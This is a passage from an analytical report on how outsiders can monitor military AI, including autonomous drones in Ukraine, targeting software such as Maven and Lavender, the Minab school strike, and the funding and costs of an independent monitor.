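Suppose that investigators have 2,000 wrecked drones and that software chose the target in 10 per cent of the attacks. That makes 200 autonomous attacks and 1,800 others. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the drones in the autonomous attacks carried an AI processor, and so did 50 per cent of the rest. A processor would then turn up in 180 wrecks from autonomous attacks and 900 from other attacks:

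180 / (180 + 900) = about 17%

Finding the processor therefore raises the probability of an autonomous attack only from 10 to 17 per cent. Now suppose that 60 per cent of the drones in autonomous attacks had no command link of any kind, compared with 3 per cent of the rest. Of the wrecks with a processor, 108 from autonomous attacks and 27 from other attacks would also lack a link:

108 / (108 + 27) = 80%

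The missing link is much stronger evidence of an autonomous attack than the processor, because it is 20 times as common in autonomous attacks as in other attacks, while the processor is only 1.8 times as common.

The 3 per cent is the least reliable number in this calculation. If the investigators had looked only for a radio receiver, they would have counted fibre-guided drones as having no link. If 30 per cent of the drones in the other attacks were guided by fibre, the 27 would become 270 and the probability would drop to 29 per cent.

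The calculation also assumes that, among drones whose targets people chose, those without a link are no more likely than the rest to carry an AI processor. In practice they may be much more likely to carry one, because a drone that flies alone to a preset place may need the processor to find its way. If all 54 of the drones in the example that had no link and whose targets people chose carried a processor, instead of half, the probability would be 67 per cent.

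| What changes | Autonomous attacks with both clues | Other attacks with both clues | Probability that the attack was autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 108 | 27 | 80% |
| 30% of the other drones have no radio receiver because they use fibre | 108 | 270 | 29% |
| Every other drone without a link has an AI processor | 108 | 54 | 67% |
| Only 1% of attacks are autonomous to begin with | 11 | 30 | 27% |

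Nobody knows the real figures for any front, and they change as armies adopt new drones. A monitor could still include its estimates when it publishes a case, so that a sceptic can dispute a particular number rather than the whole conclusion.

### The V2U, a drone with a spare way in

Many drones in Ukraine can now finish an attack after losing contact with the pilot. Usually, the pilot picks a target and software steers the last stretch. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. The Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet* similarly concluded that drones with these functions still needed general guidance from an operator, for example to identify a target. Both describe an earlier stage of the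 war, and Russian drones found since then may be more autonomous.

The V2U, a small, winged Russian drone, appeared at the front in spring 2025. Ukraine's military intelligence agency took one apart and found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a compact computer that can run image-recognition software. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025) reports that the agency also found a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, through which a pilot could fly the drone. Many accounts, however, called the V2U autonomous, and Trench Art wrote that it could strike "without human intervention".

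The computer probably also handled navigation. The agency assumed that the V2U found its way by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. United24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia's AI-powered V2U strike drone* links this method to Ukrainian jamming of satellite navigation. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, a well-trained V2U could recognise a howitzer or an armoured vehicle, which look distinctive, but would have much more trouble with the civilian cars that soldiers on both sides use near the front.

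With the invented figures above, the probability that a wreck with both a processor and a working command link came from an autonomous attack is only 8 per cent, lower than the starting probability. That figure would be a poor guide to the V2U, because its designers may have added the modem as a backup. The modem shows only that a person could have flown the drone. The evidence from the V2U therefore establishes a capability at most, as in Libya, although investigators had the drone itself in this case and only a brochure in Libya.

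### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

In the best-documented case so far, a Russian Molniya, another small winged drone, hit a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. The *New York Times* reported the investigation on 24 August. According to *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), Ukrainian investigators found a Jetson Orin but no antenna in the wreckage, and concluded that the software had been trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone missed the tanks. According to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026), the code was unencrypted and investigators could read it.

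The code is the most important find because it shows what the computer was looking for. The code and the lack of a link to a pilot make it hard to explain the attack as the work of someone watching a screen. The computer itself is weaker evidence. The V2U had carried the same type a year earlier, and Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that Russians can get one through resale markets although Nvidia doesn't sell in Russia. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS gave the chip too much weight when she called it "the best proof" that Russia is testing autonomous targeting, as Staples reports.

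TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes a recovered Molniya, possibly the same one, with no visible control antenna and only a camera and a computer inside. If those were all its parts, the drone had neither a radio nor a fibre spool, but it is hard to be sure that nothing is missing after an explosion. A monitor would also have to find out whether the two accounts describe the same drone before counting them as separate cases.

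The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the operators had directed the drone towards a particular petrol station. It seems that they chose the station and the software was to choose what to hit there. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes a drone "guided entirely" by AI, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* refers to "fully autonomous targeting". Both descriptions suggest a larger role for AI than The Insider's account does.

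Whether this was an autonomous attack depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the station, the Pentagon might class the drone as semi-autonomous, because a person selected the station and the software only picked the point of impact. If it was a tank, the weapon selected it from sensor data with nobody able to intervene, which fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. The software probably had only a small area to search, unlike a drone that searches a city for something to attack. A monitor should record who or what chose the station and who or what chose the tank.

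The legal responsibility of the people who launched the drone doesn't depend on the label. They sent an explosive to a petrol station in a city, and they had to consider who might be nearby and whether the station was a military target. The software wasn't looking for people, and the three victims died because the drone missed. A piloted drone that hit the same wall could also have killed them.

Ukraine's military, a party to the war, supplied the physical evidence. Its investigators have examined wrecks from several other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI make the final choice of target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Outsiders have an unusual chance to test this because the code is readable. A university laboratory with a copy could run it on another Jetson Orin, show it pictures of propane tanks, cars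 and people, and see what it selects. But the laboratory could not confirm that the code came from the wreck in Zaporizhzhia. Forgery would be much less likely if independent teams copied the same code from several wrecks and recorded hashes when they did.

Russia can easily make such tests harder by encrypting the next version. The Zaporizhzhia drone was experimental, and its makers may not have bothered to protect it.

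Access to wreckage also makes findings against Russia more likely than findings against Ukraine. Russian drones that fail or miss often come down in territory that Ukraine controls, where Ukrainian specialists, foreign journalists and groups such as Conflict Armament Research can examine them. Most Ukrainian attack drones come down behind Russian lines, where independent investigators have little access. A list of confirmed autonomous attacks in this war could therefore contain only Russian ones, even if Ukrainian forces were carrying them out too.

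## Can an outsider monitor AI that recommends targets to people?

Software that only recommends targets runs in a distant headquarters, so it leaves nothing at the scene of a strike, unlike the drone that hit the wall in Zaporizhzhia and left a computer in the rubble. Most of what the public knows about such software comes from people who used it or from officials who wanted to praise it.

### From a phone signal to a bomb

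The best-described example is the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that Palantir supplies to the American armed forces. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models search drone video and satellite pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An operator selects a box, compares the distance, fuel and time for each aircraft or missile that could reach the target, and orders the strike from the same screen. People are still responsible for checking the software's labels.

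Other systems rate people. Airwars and the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, give a fictional example in Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*. An army is watching a disused community centre when a phone enters the area and sends a text, which software translates as including the words "launching soon". The software matches the phone to a man named Christo and scores him from 1 to 10 on his contacts, posts and movements. He gets a seven, the lowest score that classes someone as an enemy fighter. An analyst has three minutes to check the evidence and confirms the score without finishing.

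The story is meant to show everything going wrong, so it illustrates where errors can enter but not how often they happen. The translation may be bad, the score may rest on innocent contacts, and the analyst may defer to the machine, which psychologists call automation bias. A commander could also lengthen the list of targets by lowering the threshold from seven to six, even though nobody on it had done anything new.

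An investigator at a strike site would find the same weapon fragments whether an analyst had studied the target for a week or approved it in seconds.

### Six officers and a denial

In November 2023 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army was using a system named Habsora, or "the Gospel", to recommend buildings to bomb in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published on 3 April 2024, described a second system, which at one stage had marked 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. A third, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a marked person went home.

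The evidence for Lavender came from six intelligence officers, whom +972 Magazine (2024) identified only by initials. One said that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male. At that speed, one person could clear all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. The officers also said that the army approved the system after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 per cent of them correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. But the army's own staff decided what counted as correct, and nobody outside has seen the sample.

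The army denied much of this. In a statement reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, it said it used no AI system "that identifies terrorist operatives" and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. It also said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of each target, according to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The dispute over the word "system" may be partly about labels, since a database can hold scores, but the two accounts of how analysts examined targets can't both be true of the same weeks.

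The many outlets that repeated the story added little evidence. The Guardian published its own version at the same time, but +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the paper (Fortune, 2024). Statements by Israeli officials corroborate the story better. In November 2023 the army acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff until January 2023, had already told an Israeli newspaper that a machine could produce 100 targets a day in Gaza, where the army used to produce 50 a year. Abraham also cites a 2023 lecture that is hard to reconcile with the denial, in which the head of an army AI centre described software that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants.

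The officers also said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. In December 2024 the *New York Times*, which had interviewed more than a hundred soldiers and officials, reported an order from the first day of the war that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike. That report separately supports the claim about the bombing rules, but the 20 seconds and the one-in-ten error rate still depend on the officers' word.

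### What officials say about Maven

American officials have talked about Maven more openly than Israeli officials have about Lavender, mostly to advertise its speed. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that supplied Maven's image recognition, said in 2025 that it could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. In March 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said staff could now do on one system what had taken eight or nine. Senior officials also said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets in the war with Iran (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on how well it had worked there.

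Outsiders have tried to link these general statements to particular deaths. On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find the targets. The military later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing near a parked car.

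The investigators asked Central Command whether AI had played a part. A spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. If the command can't tell which strikes used AI, the lack of any indication is very weak evidence that this one didn't. Moore's statement doesn't settle the case either, because it covered a whole night's bombing rather than the strike on one car. Airwars had reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found that they didn't cover the technology used to choose targets.

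AI's role in a strike can stay hidden long after it happens, as a case in Syria shows. In October 2019, during the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, US helicopters fired on a vehicle in the village of Barisha. Two farm workers died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. NPR interviewed him within weeks and pursued the case for years. But Maven's role became public only in 2026, when a book by the journalist Katrina Manson disclosed that it had spotted the vehicle after people missed it (Shabibi 2026, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*).

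### The school at Minab

Missiles hit a primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Airwars also identified the exact location, NPR (2026) was the first news organisation to report signs of precision weapons, and the Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the morning from footage, human rights reports and interviews. These outside investigations could not show how the school had become a target.

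By June the United States had officially conceded only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and in late October it had still not published its inquiry. Outsiders have learned about the cause mainly from unnamed people, whose explanations accumulated over seven months.

In March, people briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) that officers had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence. The school building had once been part of the base. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported much the same from former officials and people familiar with the campaign. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the targeting software contained alerts, according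 to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Bloomberg gave the fullest account in September, citing officials involved in the review who blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. According to The Decoder, Bloomberg reported that the military had missed a note identifying it as a school. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions AI but not the other three causes.

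These accounts are mostly compatible. The software can base a recommendation on an analyst's old database entry, and an officer in a hurry can approve it. Whether AI "caused" the strike depends on whether people assembling the target by hand would have rechecked that entry, which the leaks don't establish. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and is using more AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Its commanders evidently don't regard the software as the main problem.

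### What the pace of bombing can show

Armed forces that won't discuss their software often boast about how many targets they have hit, and outsiders can use those numbers to estimate the most time people could have spent reviewing each target. If *S* people each spend *H* minutes reviewing targets on a day when the force strikes *T* targets, review time can't average more than *S* × *H* / *T* person-minutes per target struck.

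Central Command said it struck 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran. It hasn't said how many people reviewed them. The best-known staffing figure comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, when about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. With 20 people on twelve-hour shifts, the limit is:

20 × 720 / 1,000 = 14.4 minutes per target

That result depends on several assumptions, and most of them are doubtful:

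- The cell in Iran was the same size as the one in the exercises. It was probably larger.
- The reviewers did nothing else for twelve hours. Any other work lowers the limit.
- One person reviewed each target. If two had to, each could spend only about seven minutes on it.
- All the review happened that day. Armies usually prepare the first strikes of a war in advance, so analysts may have had weeks, and the limit would not apply.
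- A "target" is one thing to review. A base with thirty buildings could count as one target or thirty.

The number of reviewers makes the most difference, as other reported rates show.

| Campaign | Targets struck per day | Limit with 20 reviewers | Limit with 2,000 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, first day, 2026 | 1,000 | 14 minutes | 24 hours |
| Iran, after three weeks | 300–500 | 29–48 minutes | 48–80 hours |
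| Gaza, first 23 days, 2023 | About 478 | 30 minutes | 50 hours |

The Gaza figure comes from Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), which divides the 11,000 targets Israel announced by the number of days. Even 20 reviewers could have spent half an hour on each target, so the pace is consistent with both the Lavender officers' 20 seconds and a fairly careful review. At Whitworth's rate of 1,000 decisions an hour, a 20-person cell would have 72 seconds for each, but he was describing what Maven could do, and his figure included targets that it dismissed.

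Jan Egeland, head of the Norwegian Refugee Council, writes in the foreword to *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026) that AI can generate targets faster than people can properly check them. Strike totals alone don't prove this, though it may well be true. They are more useful for testing a specific official claim. If a government said that two officers spent an hour on every target, 1,000 targets would need 2,000 officer-hours. A 20-person cell working 12-hour shifts has 240 a day, so if the targets were all struck in one day, the government would have to explain when the rest of the work was done.

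A fast campaign is also weak evidence that AI was involved. Central Command already had Maven when the United States bombed the Houthis in Yemen in 2025, yet it struck just over 1,000 targets in 52 days, fewer than 20 a day. The decision to fight a much larger war in Iran, with more aircraft and missiles, explains much of the faster pace there. Airwars has better support for saying that the rate in Iran makes AI's involvement likely, because officials had separately confirmed that AI was used.

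### Software, orders or haste

Shabibi made the most direct attempt to link Maven to civilian deaths, using Airwars' records from Somalia, where the software arrived in December 2017. Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after.

Most of that increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So about 35 of the 54 extra deaths are explained by more strikes, and the other 19 by more deaths per strike. Maven could have contributed to both by finding more targets and worse ones. But earlier in 2017 President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. That change would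 also produce more strikes and more deaths per strike. Shabibi acknowledges it, and writes that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible". His narrower conclusion, that the records contain no evidence of Maven reducing harm, is sound.

A death toll can't separate these causes, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an army bombs 100 people in their homes, its software has wrongly marked ten of them, and each strike kills five bystanders. The strikes kill 510 civilians, counting the ten people wrongly marked. With perfect software, the army would not have made the ten mistaken strikes, but the other 90 would still have killed 450 civilians. If the army had kept the faulty software but refused any strike likely to kill more than two bystanders, the toll would have been at most 210. An investigator who knew only that 510 civilians had died could not tell whether the software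 was faulty, the army accepted too many bystander deaths, or a hurried officer failed to notice children in the video.

The calculation leaves out the length of the target list, which could make software matter more. An army with 37,000 names can keep bombing long after an army with 500 has run out of targets, even if both lists are equally accurate.

The same problem arises at Minab on a smaller scale. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut back the Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent such accidents, and after the war began he complained of "stupid rules of engagement", as NPR reported. Staff cuts, permissive orders, old data and Maven were all in place on the same morning.

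Researchers could make a fairer comparison by matching strikes that used AI with strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same orders, but information about which strikes used AI is classified. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a group that works to reduce civilian casualties, sees potential for AI to save lives, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. The same secrecy keeps outsiders from counting the strikes that a warning on a screen prevented.

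### The people who know

Outsiders can establish who died, where and from what weapon, but they depend almost entirely on insiders to learn what part software played. Those insiders are an unbalanced sample. Moore, Whitworth and Stanley spoke under their own names about speed and success. The Lavender officers and most of those who described what went wrong at Minab spoke anonymously, as did all of the more than a dozen people The Washington Post (2026) interviewed about the strike and the use of AI in Iran. People who have left government are sometimes freer to speak. Manson built her history of Maven from hundreds of interviews, according to Lawfare, and some of her sources had run parts of the programme.

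Anonymity protects a source but leaves readers unable to judge what that person could have seen. Reporters can partly make up for this by finding insiders who don't know each other, because six officers from one unit who had all heard the same rumour would be little better evidence than one. They can also publish the army's reply and search for officials' earlier statements, as Abraham did with the lecture.

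American law protects members of the armed forces who take complaints to Congress or an inspector general, but not those who give classified material to a journalist. In 2021 a judge sentenced Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, to 45 months in prison for leaking documents about drone strikes. The documents showed that during five months of one operation in Afghanistan, nearly nine in ten of the people killed were not the intended targets. In Israel, Anat Kamm copied about 2,000 army documents during her military service and passed many of them to a reporter at *Haaretz*, who used them to argue that the army had planned killings in breach of a Supreme Court ruling. In 2011 a court sentenced her to four and a half years in prison, which the Supreme Court later reduced to three and a half.

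Both had handed over documents, which outsiders can check far better than testimony. But an army can more easily trace documents to the person who copied them.

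## Who pays for monitoring, and what pressures come with the money?

Monitoring groups must pay investigators to take drones apart, archive videos or spend months winning an insider's trust, but they give away most of what they produce, so they depend on outside money. The source of that money affects which subjects they can cover, how long they last and how easily a government can dismiss them as agents of their funders.

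### Where the money comes from

Landmine Monitor relies on money from many governments. For the 2025 edition, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines thanked Australia, Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Norway, Switzerland, the United States, the Holy See and some unnamed private donors. It said the American money paid only for research on contamination, casualties, clearance, teaching civilians about mines, help for victims, and funding. None of it therefore went to policy research, which covers the production, use and transfer of mines. The United States is also the only one of the ten public donors outside the Mine Ban Treaty, and in November 2024 it approved sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine.

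Such a restriction needn't reduce policy research if other donors' money is unrestricted. Suppose a monitor spends 60% of its budget on casualties and clearance and 40% on policy, and one donor provides 30% of the budget for casualties and clearance only. The other donors' 70% can cover the rest. If the restricted donor leaves, the monitor loses 30% of its budget and may shorten the policy chapters, even though that donor never paid for them.

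Since 2013 the European Union has helped pay for iTrace, Conflict Armament Research's database of weapons found in conflict areas, through a series of decisions worth millions of euros. Each decision gives the investigators a few years of steady work, but the member states must agree to every renewal.

Bellingcat publishes its accounts and earns part of its income from workshops where journalists and researchers pay to learn its methods. Under its funding policy, it doesn't take money directly from national governments. It has taken grants from the National Endowment for Democracy, a private American foundation that Congress funds, and critics have cited these grants to question its independence.

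Foundations and rich individuals pay for some of the best-known work on military AI. Georgetown's CSET, which studies Chinese military purchasing, started in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens worth several hundred million dollars. The institute works on much more than autonomous weapons, but a gift that size could fund a weapons monitor for decades.

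Even a university post can be lost if the university closes the department. In August 2025 Middlebury College said that, for financial reasons, it would end the graduate programmes of its institute in California, where Jeffrey Lewis worked when he found the Chinese silos.

| Source of money | Cost of getting it | Stability | Pressure on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants from several governments | A separate application and report for each | One departure seldom closes the project | Donors can exclude subjects |
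| One large public contract | A single negotiation | Good until it ends, perhaps overnight | The funder sets the task and may control the data |
| Foundations and rich individuals | Few applications, often quick | Lasts as long as the donor's interest | The donor's opinions and investments |
| Public donations | Constant appeals | Month to month | Popular causes raise more |
| Paid training | Investigators' time | Varies with demand | Little from donors, some from clients |
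| University posts | Teaching and administration | Good, unless the university makes cuts | The university's own funders |

### The Yale lab's two Decembers

Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab uses satellite images and online material to document attacks on civilians. It began in 2022 with $6 million in federal money, according to Yale Daily News' *Yale Humanitarian Research Lab resumes work after federal funding halt* (2025). The State Department had asked it to investigate reports that Russia was taking children from occupied parts of Ukraine. If the $6 million covered all the work until early 2025, the government paid about $2.3 million a year.

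Nathaniel Raymond, the lab's executive director, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government ended the Ukraine funding in February 2025 (*Testimony of Nathaniel A. Raymond*, 2025). The government then restored the funding for six weeks so that the lab could transfer its data to the Ukrainian government and Europol, the EU's police agency, and ended it again in June.

Euromaidan Press' *US funding for abducted Ukrainian children program restored temporarily* (2025) reported that the researchers had also lost access to their database when the contract stopped. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that none of the data had been lost, according to WORLD's *U.S. defunds search for Ukraine’s children of war*. Both accounts could be true, since the data could be intact but inaccessible to the researchers. For a monitor, losing access is nearly as bad as losing the data, at least until someone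 restores access. The lab later made the data from its last transfer public so that investigators elsewhere would have it whatever happened to the lab, Raymond said in Kyiv Post's *Left Alone*.

After losing its government contract, the lab kept going on private gifts from donors including Yale alumni, Ukrainian American groups and what Raymond called "a large number of Ukrainian grandmothers". That September it still reported finding more than 210 places where Russia held Ukrainian children for indoctrination, compared with the 115 it had expected. But staff wondered from month to month whether they would keep their jobs, according to Yale Daily News' *Efforts to find missing Ukrainian children sustained by individual donors*.

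Monitors also lose skills when experienced staff leave. In spring 2023 a Yale analyst saw a photograph of a supposed Russian orphan in front of teal and yellow wallpaper and recognized the wallpaper from a Russian propaganda picture. The analysts found a pattern in other photographs, and by December 2024 they had identified at least 314 Ukrainian children whom Russia had placed with families or listed for adoption. A replacement who had not spent months looking at those pictures would probably have missed the match.

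In December 2025 Raymond told the senators that the lab's work on the children would end within four to six weeks. Private donations kept the work going. In 2026 the lab competed for a share of a $25 million State Department programme to identify, return and rehabilitate Ukrainian children. By September the department was restructuring the programme, as Raufoglu reported in *Yale Tracking Of Ukrainian Children Taken By Russia At Risk*. The lab's researchers faced losing their jobs by December, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Zbog procedure u SAD ugrožen rad na Jejlu na praćenju ukrajinske dece*.

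The newsletter The Intellectualist (2026) reported in *Russia Took Tens of Thousands of Ukrainian Children* that on 30 November the lab published a report documenting transfers of as many as 38,601 children. Three days after the lab's report, Stanovych (2026) wrote in *Ukraine has returned 2,881 children Russia deported or forcibly transferred since 2022* that the lab could run out of cash around Christmas. The lab had given nearly the same forecast a year before. It has some reason to be pessimistic about the date, because warning of closure helps it raise money, but it can't hire anyone for a three-year project when its funding is this uncertain.

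Public donations may also work better for this lab than for others. Abducted children move people to give, and the lab's Ukrainian American supporters had a personal connection to the subject. A monitor that compares versions of drone software would have trouble finding donors like these.

The American cuts of 2025 affected mine action as well as Yale. The ICBL-CMC, which runs the landmine and cluster munition campaigns, said in its *Statement on International Cooperation and Assistance* (2025) that an American funding freeze early in the year had stalled some mine-action programmes and ended others. Some other donors were also cutting back or considering it, partly to spend more on defence. The United States, Germany and the EU had provided about $470 million of the $761 million in international mine-action funding in 2024, or 62 per cent. Most of this funding pays for clearance rather than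 monitoring. But casualty researchers ask clearance teams and clinics, among others, for information, so a monitor can lose evidence even when its own grants survive.

### Can donors change the findings?

Donors influence which subjects monitors study. The State Department gave the Yale lab its task in Ukraine, a task that suited American policy at the time. That doesn't make the findings wrong. The lab found many of the children through selfies that Russian-installed officials had posted with their locations, which anyone could check.

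The lab's work in Sudan shows how a funder might also limit what a monitor says. The lab had been studying the war there for the State Department since May 2023, and by November it had concluded that the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, were about to attack the city of El Fasher. In January 2024 it declined further State Department money so that it could warn about the threat independently, according to *Written Testimony* (2026), Raymond's statement to a British parliamentary committee. The lab published its first independent report on 16 April, after finding private donors. By then fighters had begun burning the farming villages that fed the city.

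The lab published nearly 70 reports during the siege, and Raymond says it also briefed British officials more than two dozen times. The city fell in October 2025, and the UN human rights office later concluded that at least 6,000 people were killed in the first six days of the massacre. The lab's independence let it publish its warnings, but governments still didn't prevent the attack. The lab still reports on both sides of the war. In November 2026 it confirmed that the Sudanese army, the paramilitaries' enemy, had bombarded buildings in residential areas of El Nahud, according to allAfrica's *Yale Lab Confirms Saf Strafing En Nahud, West Kordofan* (2026).

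There is also evidence that monitors will publish findings their donors dislike. In 2017 Conflict Armament Research, with EU money, reported that Islamic State fighters had weapons and ammunition made in EU countries. The United States and Saudi Arabia had bought some of this material and given it to Syrian opposition groups, breaking promises to the exporting countries not to pass it on. The finding therefore embarrassed the United States more than the EU. Landmine Monitor is a clearer example, because it lists Ukraine as violating the Mine Ban Treaty even though two of its funders, Germany and Norway, arm Ukraine.

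Self-censorship is harder to detect, because an analyst who avoids a subject publishes nothing on it that a reader could check. For *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022), Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas interviewed grant managers and analysts who work on nuclear weapons policy, and heard accounts of analysts holding back to keep funders happy.

Disclosing funding sources helps readers look for donor influence. Landmine Monitor's note about its American funding is a good model because readers can see which chapters that money could not have paid for. But its donor list omits amounts, so readers can't tell how badly losing any one donor would hurt the project.

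A cap on each donor's share of the budget would make it easier for a monitor to refuse a donor's demand. If a donor who pays a share *s* of the yearly budget leaves, a monitor with *r* years of spending in reserve can carry on without cuts for *r*/*s* years. With a reserve of six months, a monitor that loses a donor paying 25 per cent of its budget can carry on for 0.5 / 0.25, or two years. A monitor with one funder and the same reserve would have six months.

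The Mine Ban Treaty's support unit, which helps member governments carry out the treaty, shows how useful a reserve can be. In 2024 it received CHF 546,164 from 24 states and spent CHF 758,348 (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit, *Financial Update*, 2025). Money left over from 2023 covered the shortfall, which was 28 per cent of spending, and the unit also held almost a year's spending in reserve. Its contributors in 2024 included Thailand and Cambodia, which would be fighting over new mines by the summer of 2025, and Estonia and Finland, which would soon leave the treaty.

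Donors also shouldn't decide what a monitor publishes. No donor government sits on the committee that reviews Landmine Monitor, but two of the committee's five member organisations, DanChurchAid and Humanity & Inclusion, run clearance or victim assistance programmes that governments pay for. They have an interest in how the Monitor describes the need for that money, even if they never act on that interest.

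### Money from those who build the weapons

Nine of Landmine Monitor's ten public donors had given up the weapon it tracks. A military AI monitor could not recruit the same donors on that basis, because Australia, France, Germany and the United States all develop or buy weapons that use AI. A ministry might fund research on Russian drones but exclude its own. If several donors did this, the monitor could publish accurate reports on Russia and China but almost nothing on its donors.

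The monitor could take government money only if the donor accepted that the same research would cover its own forces. Some governments would refuse, and their refusals would be worth publishing. Money from states that want a treaty, such as Austria, brings milder pressure, since alarming findings help their case.

AI companies have money and technical knowledge, but several sell to armed forces. If Anthropic paid for a study of OpenAI's Pentagon contract, few readers would trust it, even if every fact were right. Free software can also make a monitoring group dependent on a company. Researchers already use language models to sort thousands of Chinese purchase notices, and a group that built its system around one company's donated model would have a strong reason not to offend that company.

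Sometimes the connection is indirect. Moskovitz, whose foundation started CSET, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Anthropic favours tight controls on chip exports to China, and CSET's paper on the Chinese military's demand for American chips supports them too. This doesn't show that the money affected the analysis. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, and in 2025 his own AI company won a Pentagon contract. The institute has since criticised the terms the Pentagon wants from AI companies, so the gift doesn't seem to have silenced it.

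A monitor could adopt a strict rule of refusing money and free services from any company that sells AI to armed forces, while still asking all such companies for information. The rule would be harder to apply to foundations, whose donors may hold shares in dozens of companies. For foundation grants, the monitor could publish the holdings it knows about and let readers judge.

### What a military AI monitor might cost

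The figures below are illustrative. They assume an editorial team of twelve, the number who worked on Landmine Monitor 2025, and a pilot with four. They also assume an average salary of CHF 110,000, plus social charges of 20 per cent, the rate budgeted in the *2025 Annual Report* of the Convention on Cluster Munitions Implementation Support Unit. The other prices are guesses that a real project would replace with quotes.

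| Item | Assumption | Full monitor (CHF) | Pilot (CHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | 12 or 4, full-time | 1,584,000 | 528,000 |
| Country researchers | 15 or 5, part-time, at 30,000 each | 450,000 | 150,000 |
| Satellite images | 200 or 100, at 500 each | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Forensics laboratory | Two engineers and 136,000 for equipment and tests; the pilot pays a university for each case | 400,000 | 60,000 |
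| Legal defence | Insurance and advice before publication | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| Security | Protected devices, training, regular checks | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| Travel, translation, software | | 200,000 | 80,000 |
| Office and administration | 15% of the items above | 455,100 | 160,200 |
| **Total** | | **3,489,100** | **1,228,200** |

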